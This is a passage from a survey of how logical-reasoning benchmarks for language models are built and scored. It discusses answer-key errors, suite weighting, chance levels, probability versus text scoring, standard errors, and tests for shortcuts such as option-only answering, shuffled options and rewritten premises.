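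That loss is tolerable. The greater danger is that labelling errors affect some models more than others, because a model may misread a sentence in the same way as the person who labelled it, or may have seen the labels in training. A model that gets 175 of the 185 sound items right and agrees with the key on 12 of the 17 faulty ones scores 187 of 202, or 92.6%. It ranks above a perfect reasoner, which scores 91.6%, although its true accuracy is only 89.1%. Any score above 91.6% on the original labels means that the model gave some of the same wrong answers as the key.

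Recent models score close enough to this limit for it to matter. *HyperLogic* tested three strong 2026 models on 200 FOLIO items. GLM-5.3 scored 86.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 84.5%, a spread of three items. If the 200 items have the same error rate as the validation split, about 17 have wrong labels, which could account for more than half of the 28 to 31 answers marked wrong for each model. On SATBench and ZebraLogic, where programs compute the answers, the same models scored 97% to 100%, though those items may also be easier.

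The models nearly tie on FOLIO but differ widely on HyperLogic's own harder items, which count as correct only if every sub-question is right. On those, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 51.8% and GLM-5.3 45.6%. FOLIO can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but ranking strong models requires the corrected labels. Errors in the answer key distort scores even more in a subset of items that models fail, because such a subset is likely to contain a higher share of faulty items.

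## Assembling a suite and scoring instruction-tuned models

Even when every reference answer is correct, a model's published score on a benchmark suite depends on which test sets the builder combined, how much each one counts towards the average, and how a program scored the model's replies.

### GLoRE's twelve test sets

In GLoRE, their suite for instruction-tuned models, Liu and colleagues combined 12 test sets with 72,848 items in all.

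| Test set | Possible answers | Items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, English | 4 options | 1,572 | 25% |
| LogiQA 2.0, Chinese | 4 options | 1,594 | 25% |
| LogiQA22 (2022 civil service papers) | 4 options | 1,354 | 25% |
| ReClor, validation set | 4 options | 500 | 25% |
| AR-LSAT | 5 options | 230 | 20% |
| ConTRoL, logic questions only | 3 labels | 805 | 33.3% |
| HELP | 3 labels | 35,891 | 33.3% |
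| TaxiNLI | 3 labels | 10,071 | 33.3% |
| NaN-NLI | 3 labels | 259 | 33.3% |
| FraCaS | 3 labels | 346 | 33.3% |
| RuleTaker | Yes or no | 10,068 | 50% |
| ProofWriter | Yes or no | 10,158 | 50% |

The first five sets are multiple-choice reading questions, and the next four test natural language inference. Liu and colleagues group FraCaS with the yes-or-no sets, although it also allows "neutral" as an answer. The size of the English LogiQA 2.0 set is the total minus the sizes of the other eleven sets.

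HELP tests which inferences hold when a word is replaced with a broader or narrower one. For example, "no dogs barked" entails "no poodles barked", but "some dogs barked" does not entail "some poodles barked". NaN-NLI tests negation that applies to only part of a clause, and TaxiNLI labels items from an older inference dataset by the kind of reasoning they require.

HELP, TaxiNLI, RuleTaker and ProofWriter supply about 91% of the items, and HELP alone supplies almost half, but the overall average gives all 12 sets the same weight. The published average for Falcon, one of the models tested, is 32.28%, which matches its 12 accuracies only when they are weighted equally. Weighting them by number of items would give 37.4%. Because the sets have equal weight, one AR-LSAT question moves the average as much as 156 HELP items do.

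Weighting the sets equally is better, since otherwise a test of broader and narrower words would dominate a score for logical reasoning. But the average still depends on which sets are included. Three of the 12 come from the Chinese civil service examination, so they make up a quarter of the average.

### The average chance level

The chance level of the whole suite has to use the same weights as the score. GLoRE has four sets with four options, one with five options, five with three labels and two with two answers:

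(4 × 25% + 1 × 20% + 5 × 33.3% + 2 × 50%) / 12 = 32.2%

Without solved examples, the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA averaged 32.34% and the 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon averaged 32.28%. Neither model did better overall than random guessing, so these averages are no evidence that either could reason, although Liu and colleagues take the similar scores to suggest comparable reasoning ability. Falcon's average is also almost exactly at chance when weighted by number of items, which raises the chance level to 37.3%.

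Falcon scored above chance on RuleTaker (56%) and NaN-NLI (53%), but only 13% on AR-LSAT and 16% on ConTRoL. An average near chance can hide differences like these, so a suite's results should include the chance level for each set as well as for the average.

Later models did much better. GPT-4 averaged 66.34%, DeepSeek R1 75.14% and QwQ-32B, a small open-weight reasoning model, 78.95%. QwQ-32B scored 93.8% on ReClor and 92.4% on AR-LSAT, which uses law school logic games, but 61.5% on HELP, which tests reasoning with quantifiers. Its average is therefore a poor guide to how well it does on either kind of problem.

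### LogiEval's exams and results

LogiEval's 6,235 questions come from sources including the Chinese civil service examination, the LSAT and GMAT, Indian banking and business school tests, and several IQ and aptitude tests. Liu and colleagues left each question in its original English or Chinese, which avoids the translation problems of LogiQA.

The questions come in ten task formats. Textual entailment has the most questions (3,402), followed by argument analysis (1,354). The smaller formats include syllogisms, family relationships ("blood relations"), and artificial languages, where the solver works out a code and applies it.

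Liu and colleagues tested seven reasoning models available in 2025:

| Model | All questions | Deductive questions | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.4% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.8% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3% | 77.2% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 79.8% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Grok 3 | 79.6% | 73.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.1% | 77.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.7% | 72.6% | 56.9% |

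Of the four reasoning types, deduction had the lowest score for every model except R1, which scored slightly lower on abduction. The ranking in the first column is doubtful because R1's average across the four types, weighted by the number of questions, is 79.4%, not the published 81.4%. The same calculation gives Gemini 80.6%, close to its published total, and puts it first. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the table is more useful for understanding LogiEval than for choosing a model.

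Liu and colleagues describe the syllogism scores of Grok 3 and o4-mini, 52% and 55%, as "near-random" on five-option questions. That is a mistake, because chance with five options is 20%. If Grok 3 solved some questions and guessed on the rest, it would need to solve about 40% of them to score 52%:

(51.9 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.40

That is weak for a leading model of its time, especially when R1 would need to solve about 67%, but it is far better than guessing.

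### Scoring one item

In the choir example, the right option is B, "Ben is not a member of the choir", because every member can read music and Ben cannot. To score a model on this item, a testing program first inserts the premises, question and options into a prompt template. The LogiQA template in EvalScope requires the entire response to be "ANSWER:" and a letter. LogiEval's template instead requires the response to end with the answer in a set form, so the model can first write that Ben cannot read music and that every member can. The two templates therefore test an ordinary instruction-tuned model differently, since it can write out its reasoning before answering only under the second. The difference matters less for a reasoning model that writes its steps in a separate block before the response.

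A template also has to match the number of options in each question. LogiEval's printed template lists options A to D, although 879 questions have five options and 3,766 have three. The team presumably adapted it, because a three-option question has no option D. If a five-option question were shown without option E, even a perfect reasoner could not choose the right answer when it was E.

The program then wraps the prompt in the model's chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. It also limits the reply to a set number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of this limit by testing Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. The shorter limit cut off 59% of the replies. When Verma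 switched on the model's separate reasoning block and kept the limit at 256, the reasoning used up every token and accuracy fell to 8.4%. Deduction items with long proofs are likely to have the same problem, since the replies that need the most steps are cut off first.

### Reading the answer from probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester can use these probabilities to score the choir item without generating any text. The simplest method compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the start of the reply and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

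Another method scores the full text of each option. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives the formula for an option *y* with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₗ after a prompt *x*:

L(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ log p(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

An option's total is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Log probabilities are never positive, so long options tend to get lower totals. To reduce this bias, the tester divides each total by the option's length.

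These methods suited fine-tuned baselines and early general models, which could not give a readable written answer, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains.

An instruction-tuned model may have no intention-like commitment to a letter at the start of its reply, because its training favours conversational openings.

An instruction-tuned model might begin its reply to the choir question with "Let's" or "Sure". If "Let's" has a probability of 90% at that point, "A" 0.03% and "B" 0.02%, the scoring program records A, even if the model would have worked through the premises and answered B.

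Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They gave six instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and compared each model's most probable first letter with the answer in its written reply.

| Model | Questions where the two differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
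| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave different answers to half the questions, but their accuracies differ by only six points. Both answers were wrong on many questions, and when only one was right, it sometimes came from one method and sometimes from the other. Two scoring methods can therefore produce similar accuracies without agreeing on individual questions, which matters for identifying the inferences a model gets wrong.

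The mismatch for Llama 2 7B on opinion questions was over 60%, partly because it often refused to answer. Telling models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

Verma found a larger effect on a newer model, recorded as Qwen3-14B. Reading the answer from written replies gave 77.2% on a sample of MMLU. Scoring the options by probability gave 75.8% when the prompt had five solved examples and no chat template, but comparing first letters after a chat template gave 21.1%, about the same as guessing. The same kind of gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so there is no standard correction.

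The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters can give a sensible score when the prompt leads directly to a letter. They are a poor choice for deduction items that need written steps, because the model has to answer before writing those steps. As a compromise, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) measures the letter probabilities after the model has reasoned.

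Probability scoring also can't be used on several commercial models, because they don't reveal their probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses probabilities for open-weight models and written answers for closed ones. In a table that mixes the two methods, part of any gap between open and closed models may come from the scoring. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports lower scores from probabilities than from written answers on every multiple-choice benchmark it covered, which would put the open models at a disadvantage.

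### Reading the answer from text

Scoring a written reply requires a rule for extracting the chosen option, and a simple rule can easily go wrong. A model might answer the choir question with "A does not follow, because Cleo may read music without being a member. Ben cannot be a member, so the answer is B." A program that takes the first standalone capital letter would record A. One that takes the last would record B here, but would fail if the model ended with a remark about option D.

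Verma scored the same set of a model's replies to the mathematics problems with three answer-extraction rules to see how much the choice of rule affects accuracy. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for phrases such as "answer is".

A second language model can extract the answers instead. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), an extractor model reads each reply and reports the final choice, or reports that the reply contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones. It is instructed not to solve the question itself. This method handles more varied wording than a fixed rule, but a tester should still compare a sample of the answers it extracts with those a person extracts from the same replies.

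### When a format failure looks like a logic failure

Most scoring programs mark a reply without a readable answer as wrong. The score is then the product of two quantities:

score = share of replies with a readable answer × accuracy on those replies

A model that reasons correctly on 90% of items but gives a readable answer on only 70% of all items scores 63%, assuming its format failures are unrelated to difficulty. A model that always follows the format and reasons correctly on 63% of items gets the same score. *QVAC Genesis III* distinguishes these cases by reporting a "valid answer rate" beside accuracy.

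Scores well below chance are a useful warning. A model with no logical ability should still score about 20% on AR-LSAT if it always picks an option, but Falcon scored 12.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute such scores to difficulty with logical reasoning. Missing answers are a likelier explanation. If Falcon was guessing whenever it gave a readable answer, a score of 12.7% would mean that only about 64% of its replies had one:

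12.7 / 20 = 0.635

Falcon's 16% on ConTRoL is less clear, because a model that always chose a rare label would also score below 33%. Checking the raw replies would show which explanation is right.

Solved examples in the prompt can correct how a model formats its answers, which makes their effect on scores hard to interpret. With five examples from each dataset, GPT-4's GLoRE average rose from 66.3% to 75.8% and LLaMA's from 32.3% to 39.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to superficial statistical patterns. The examples also showed the models how to write an answer and, for RuleTaker and ProofWriter, whether an unproved statement counts as false. Without the percentage of valid answers in each condition, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

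Some testers drop unreadable replies instead of marking them wrong. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran six reasoning models on questions from LogiQA, ReClor and other sets, and excluded about 6.5% of the outputs, mainly because they were empty or repeated themselves endlessly. The exclusion did little harm to their study of confidence estimates, but it could matter a great deal in a ranking. On their evaluation questions, about 15% of the outputs are missing for Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, compared with 2% for QwQ-32B. If both models were right on 80% of the remaining questions, they would tie, but marking the missing outputs wrong would lower their scores to 68% and 78%.

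Whether a format failure should lower a model's score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) scores written answers in a required format and acknowledges that this mixes knowledge with instruction-following, but argues that following a format is a minimal requirement for a modern model. That is fair for a test of usefulness, but a tester making a claim about deduction should report the valid answer rate, the accuracy with missing answers counted as wrong, and the accuracy with them excluded.

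### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the questions its builder could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for items marked right or wrong, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that scores 90% on AR-LSAT's 230 test questions:

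SE = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 230) = 0.0198, or about 2 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 86% to 94%. R1's 90.0% and QwQ-32B's 92.4% on this set are therefore too close to show which model is better.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the questions as independent. *From LSAT* (2021) reports that the AR-LSAT test questions come from only 40 passages, each describing a logic game, with almost six questions per game. A model that misreads one rule may miss several questions about the same game. If a model always got either every question in a game right or every question wrong, there would be only 40 independent observations, and the standard error would be 4.7 points. The true standard error lies somewhere between 2 and 4.7 points. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which uses the results to measure how much a model tends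 to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

The formula also fails for perfect scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses an official test of 77 questions. If a model answers all 77 correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were known exactly. But a model with a true accuracy of 96% would get all 77 right about 4% of the time.

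When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than treating their scores as separate samples. Suppose model A alone is right on 14 AR-LSAT questions, model B alone is right on 6, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 210. A leads by 8 questions, or 3.5 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. Miller's paired method, which uses the difference on each question, reduces it to about 1.9 points because questions that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. A's lead is still slightly less than 1.96 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

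Small datasets limit the precision of a suite's equally weighted average. GLoRE's average has a standard error of at most 0.54 points if the items are independent, and its three smallest sets account for two-thirds of the variance, so adding items to a large set such as HELP would barely improve precision. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) capped each of its fifteen datasets at 1,000 items when testing ChatGPT. The same cap would reduce GLoRE from 72,848 items to 9,140 but raise the maximum standard error only to 0.61 points. A builder with limited resources would do better to find more logic games than to run all of HELP.

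### Repeated runs

A model can answer the same question differently each time because the program running it usually chooses each token partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always chooses the most probable token. Liu and colleagues used 0.7 for LogiEval.

Running each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this source of noise. In Miller's example, answers are marked right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A tester who runs 230 questions four times should therefore average the four marks for each question and enter 230, not 920, as *n* in the formula.

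Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to save compute, unless zero is the setting of interest. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at the normal temperature may get it right every time at zero, so the score would not measure how the model performs at its normal temperature.

### Requiring every answer to be right

An average also doesn't show whether a model is reliable. A score of 75% could mean that the model always solves the same three-quarters of the questions, or that it solves every question three times out of four. Testers can distinguish these cases by running each question several times and giving credit only if the model answers correctly every time.

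*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, four for each prompt, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues applied this rule to 18 models in November 2026.

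The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of families, since the chance of getting 16 attempts right would be 0.978^16, or about 0.70. Its errors must have clustered in a few families.

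Only 57 of the exam's families are text-only, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the exam is not a test of deduction. But its scoring rule would work well for logic, where a builder can change the wording of an item without changing what follows from it. In the choir item, "every member of the choir can read music" could become "only people who can read music are members of the choir". Other variants could rename the people or reorder the premises. A model that can reliably apply modus tollens should get every variant right. With one attempt at each of four variants, a model that guessed among four options would get them all right only 0.4% of the time.

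All-correct scoring, however, magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key. If 8.4% of labels were wrong, as in FOLIO's original validation set, and the errors were independent, a perfect reasoner would pass only about 70% of four-item families. Builders who use this scoring should therefore generate the variants with a program that also computes their answers, and check that each rewording keeps the original meaning.

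## Testing whether models can score well without deducing

Even when the answer key is sound and the score is precise, a model may have scored well without deducing. For example, if the right option tends to be the longest, a model can score well by picking long options. A shortcut is a feature like this that reveals the answer without the reasoning an item is meant to test. Testers look for shortcuts by hiding part of each item, changing its form while keeping its logic, and changing its subject while keeping its form.

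### Answering ReClor from the options alone

Yu and colleagues removed the passage and the question from every ReClor item, leaving only the four options. They then trained five language models (GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) to choose among them. The models scored between 41.7% and 43.2% on the test items, where random choice would score 25%. A model would score about 42.5% if it identified the right option in 23% of the items and chose at random in the rest.

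Some of the clues are simple. In the training questions, 65% of the uses of "motive" are in right options, although only a quarter of all options are right. Right options are also slightly longer, averaging 23.1 words and word pieces against 21.8.

To find the questions with such clues, Yu and colleagues trained each of five models four times with different random seeds and listed the questions it answered correctly every time. The lists ranged from 200 questions for RoBERTa to 245 for GPT-2. Together, they covered 440 of the 1,000 test questions, which became the "easy" subset. The other 560 became the "hard" subset.

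Some of the 440 questions may contain no dependable clue to the answer. Yu and colleagues consider luck nearly eliminated because four independent guesses would all be right on only about four questions in a thousand. But four runs of one model are not independent. If every run learned to pick the longest option, all four would be right whenever that option happened to be correct.

The larger version of RoBERTa shows how much the passage contributes in each subset:

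| What RoBERTa-large received | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 69.5% | 22.5% | 43.2% |
| Question and options | 72.0% | 25.2% | 45.8% |
| Passage, question and options | 75.5% | 40.0% | 55.6% |

Giving RoBERTa the full item instead of the options alone raised its accuracy by only six points on the easy questions and by 17.5 points on the hard ones. Its overall score of 55.6% therefore overstates how well it used the passages.

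Human results give no sign that the hard questions need harder reasoning. Ten graduate students answered ten questions each and scored 57.1% on the easy questions and 67.2% on the hard ones. With only 100 answers, the ten-point difference could be due to chance.

The subset is also limited because it contains the questions that RoBERTa and similar models failed at least once, so a related model would probably do worse on it even if no question contained a shortcut. An unrelated model gives a fairer comparison. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Jian and Yang, 2024) reports that, when given three solved examples, GPT-4o scored 90.5% on the easy questions and 88.4% on the hard ones, while GPT-3.5 scored 61.8% and 55.4%. The team also trained the smaller Mistral 7B on ReClor's training questions and altered versions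 of them. Its gap was much wider, with 78.8% on the easy questions and 65.2% on the hard ones.

The clues that the 2020 models learned can't explain GPT-4o's 88.4%, though other clues or memorised questions might.

### Why LogiQA's result is weak evidence

Liu and colleagues tested LogiQA in a similar way in 2020. Without the passage, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92%, and they concluded that the dataset has no strong bias.

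The drop in score looks less reassuring when compared with chance. RoBERTa scored 10.3 points above chance with the passage and 3.9 points above chance without it, so it kept 38% of its small advantage. A model that learned so little from complete items may also have been too weak to find the shortcuts in incomplete ones, so its score without the passage is a minimum for what a better model could achieve.

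Liu and colleagues also tested the shortcut of choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage. That option is correct on 28.37% of questions, slightly above chance, so a perfect solver would choose it that often. RoBERTa chose it on 32.08% of questions, BERT on 34.23%, and an older model called the co-matching network on 40.74%. The models therefore favoured options that share words with the passage, the older ones usually more than RoBERTa. The test does not cover other shortcuts, such as using the length or tone of an option.

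### Hiding the question from current models

Newer models also beat chance without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks cover school science (ARC), college subjects (MMLU) and graduate subjects (SuperGPQA), so none is a logic benchmark. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, whose questions usually have four options.

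Balepur and colleagues then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote, and some of it was shallow. One model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". Another, given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

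More often, the models recalled relevant facts, rejected false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. Balepur and colleagues argue that such success need not be a flaw, since it uses knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, applies this idea by flagging an item only if at least two of three strong models solve it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one.

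That rule is too lenient for a test of deduction. A model may correctly guess that the missing question was "Which of the following must be true?", but it still has no premises to deduce an answer from. If it reconstructs the premises from the options, it is using abduction. Builders of deduction benchmarks should therefore flag every item that models reliably solve without the passage.

The number of shortcuts a tester finds also depends on the method used. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the answer options, and 41% after training on options alone, where chance is 10%. Training lets a model learn patterns from thousands of answers that it would otherwise have to find without help. It makes sense to run both tests, because prompting estimates what a model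 might exploit in an ordinary test and training estimates how much there is to exploit.

### Removing only some of the premises

A model may refuse a prompt with no passage, or answer it carelessly, because the task is odd. Testers can reduce this problem by removing only the premises the proof needs. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) describes such a test on 60 items from ProverQA, a generated benchmark. When the general rules were removed, the score of GPT-4o writing out its steps fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 65.0% to 53.3%. The paper interprets these drops as evidence that the models do not rely heavily on background knowledge.

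The drops are hard to interpret if answers are still marked against the original key. Once the necessary rule is gone, a statement that was true becomes unknown, so a perfect reasoner would be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues allow for this in a similar test, in which they swap passages between JustLogic items. A model that reasons correctly should now answer "uncertain" every time, so accuracy should be compared with 35.0%, the share of items whose original answer was "uncertain". Testers can also count the "uncertain" answers directly.

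Researchers also have to check that the text left after a deletion is insufficient to solve the item. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports that models still solved some linguistic puzzles after the researchers deleted context needed for the solution, but acknowledges that a good enough solver might recover part of that context from regularities in the language. If a deduction item is written in formulas, a theorem prover can determine whether the remaining formulas entail the answer.

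### Shuffling the options

A model that has learned the position of an answer, or that favours option A, should do worse when the options are reordered. In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) shuffled the options in the validation questions of ReClor and both versions of LogiQA. In a separate set, they replaced each correct option with "none of the other options is correct".

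| Questions | Model | Original | Options shuffled | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | GPT-3.5 | 57.0% | 57.3% | 19.2% |
| ReClor | GPT-4 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% |
| LogiQA | GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 39.5% | 24.5% |
| LogiQA | GPT-4 | 43.2% | 52.8% | 10.1% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | GPT-3.5 | 50.9% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | GPT-4 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 17.3% |

Shuffling made little difference on ReClor. On LogiQA it raised GPT-4's score by almost ten points, which memorised positions would not explain. On LogiQA 2.0 it halved both scores, to about chance.

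Bao and colleagues consider LogiQA 2.0 the most reliable of the three because it was too new to be in the models' training data. If so, the models can't have memorised where its answers were, and shuffling the options should have lowered scores least there. A program may have shuffled the options without updating the answer key, in which case any model would score about 25%. A version of Alpaca 7B that the team had trained on all three datasets also fell on LogiQA 2.0, from 64.1% to 21.6%, but lost only about five points on ReClor. Until somebody checks the files, the two drops on LogiQA 2.0 are poor evidence about reasoning.

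A single shuffle can also hide a model's dependence on option order, because the questions it newly gets wrong may be offset by others it newly gets right. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DivLogicEval*, use a stricter test that moves the four options through every position in turn and counts a question as correct only if the model answers all four versions correctly. GPT-3.5's score on ReClor fell from 57.3% under the usual scoring to 32.1% under this rule, and its score on LogiQA 2.0 fell from 51.9% to 15.9%.

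Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. If GPT-3.5 had solved some ReClor questions reliably and guessed the rest, a score of 57.3% would mean that it solved 43% of the questions, and it would pass at least that many under the stricter rule. It passed only 32.1%, so order affected some of the questions it could otherwise answer. Harder reading can't explain this, since all four versions contain the same words.

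### Replacing the right option

Bao and colleagues' replacement test caused much larger drops. In one ReClor question, the premises are that people with no keyboard skills cannot use a computer, and that people who cannot use a computer cannot write essays in a word processor. The correct option is that anyone who can write essays in a word processor has some keyboard skills. The test replaces that option with "none of the other options is correct", so a solver has to reject the three others, such as the claim that some keyboard skills are enough to write essays in a word processor.

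Bao and colleagues replaced the correct answer to each ReClor question with "none of the other options is correct". A model that finds answers by deduction should be able to rule out the other options and choose the new one. GPT-4 scored 14.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it systematically avoided the new option. Bao and colleagues take the low scores to mean that the models lack strong logical reasoning.

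But the replacement also changes the task. Many ReClor questions ask which option *most* strengthens or weakens an argument. With the best option gone, the next best may still strengthen the argument a little, so choosing it is reasonable. "None" is clearly correct only when a question asks what must be true, and few ReClor questions do. The altered prompt told models, "You can also say there is no correct answer", but the scoring program looked for a letter, so a model that gave that answer in words might have been marked wrong.

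Adding solved examples to the prompt can show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar format. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) includes new questions about ReClor's options, some with "None of the above choices" as the right answer. Accuracy on those was 13.7% when no example in the prompt had that answer and 40.9% when one did. The unfamiliar format therefore probably explains much of the drop, although 40.9% is still low.

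Training on altered questions introduces a new shortcut. Bao and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on LogiQA 2.0 with half of the training questions altered. It then scored 76.9% on questions whose correct option had been replaced with "none of the other options is correct", but 35.4% on the originals. It had probably learned to choose that phrase whenever it appeared, because it was always the right answer in these sets. To prevent this, a builder should also make versions in which the phrase replaces a wrong option, so that a model that always chose it would get all of those questions wrong.

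### Rewriting the premises in an equivalent form

Replacing a premise with a logically equivalent one changes a question more deeply than reordering its answer options. "All dogs are mammals" and "nothing that is not a mammal is a dog" are true in the same circumstances, so swapping one for the other cannot change what follows.

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, used this idea to build LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions. Despite the name, its logic items come from FOLIO, not LogiQA. For each of these 272 items, GPT-4o simplified the premises and then rewrote them with rules such as double negation. The theorem prover Prover9 and two people checked the results. The models had to say whether the conclusion was true or false, so chance is about 50%. These are the scores without solved examples:

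| Model | Simplified premises | Rewritten premises | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% | 42 |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 69% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 68% | 10 |

Borah and colleagues conclude that the models depend on surface patterns instead of understanding. Scores also dropped on their other tasks, which cover family relationships, number series and directions, but some of those rewrites give the model extra work. In one version of the number series, the model has to decode digits written as 32-character strings.

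Surprisingly, GPT-5 lost the most, although it was the best model on the simplified items. The rewritten items printed in the paper suggest a reason. In one, the original premises are that every game selling over a million copies enters a Top 10 list and that *The Legend of Zelda* sold more than a million, so the game is on the list. The rewritten premise makes sales of a million "a necessity" for a game *not to be excluded* from the list. This turns a sufficient condition into a necessary one, so sales of a million no longer guarantee a place. GPT-5 gave this explanation and answered "false". Borah and colleagues marked it wrong for reversing the implication, although the reversal was already in the rewritten premise.

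Their example of the method is also faulty. They rewrite "Humans are mammals" as a denial that if anything is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. In first-order logic, denying an "if … then" statement means asserting that its first part is true and its second part false. The rewrite therefore adds the claim that at least one thing is not an animal.

Another printed item begins with the premise that Diamond Mine is a professional wrestling stable formed in WWE. The rewrite replaces this premise with the claim that no contradiction would arise if it were false, which does not imply that it is true.

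Prover9 would not catch mistakes in the English, and a few printed examples can't establish the error rate for all 272 items. If such errors are common, a careful model would lose more marks than one that guesses the intended meaning, which would fit GPT-5's large drop.

### Separating logic from difficult reading

Even a correct rewrite may be harder to read, and stacked negations slow people down too. Borah and colleagues report that two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both the original and the rewritten questions. This suggests that people could work out the intended meaning, but they may have done so even where the sentence did not state it.

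Better controls start from an item's formulas. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) describes a tool that edits the formulas without changing the label, then translates the result back into English. A tester can recompute the answer after each edit and compare the new English with its formula. Models of every size and family tested in the paper behaved inconsistently. They sometimes adapted correctly to a changed logical operator but often failed to follow its consequences. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, likewise found that even strong models often gave different answers to logically equivalent inputs.

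A tester can measure the effect of difficult reading separately by asking the model to restate each rewritten premise in plain words before solving the item. The failure is in reading if any restatement is wrong, and in deduction if they are all right but the answer is still wrong. As another control, the tester can add the same number of words and negations to premises the proof doesn't use.

Tests that use equivalent rewrites also need rewrites that change the answer, since a model that ignored every "not" might pass if the answer always stayed the same. *RobustLR* (2022) therefore pairs equivalence sets with contrast sets, which make small changes to the logic. The fine-tuned models of the time were inconsistent on both, especially when sentences contained negation.

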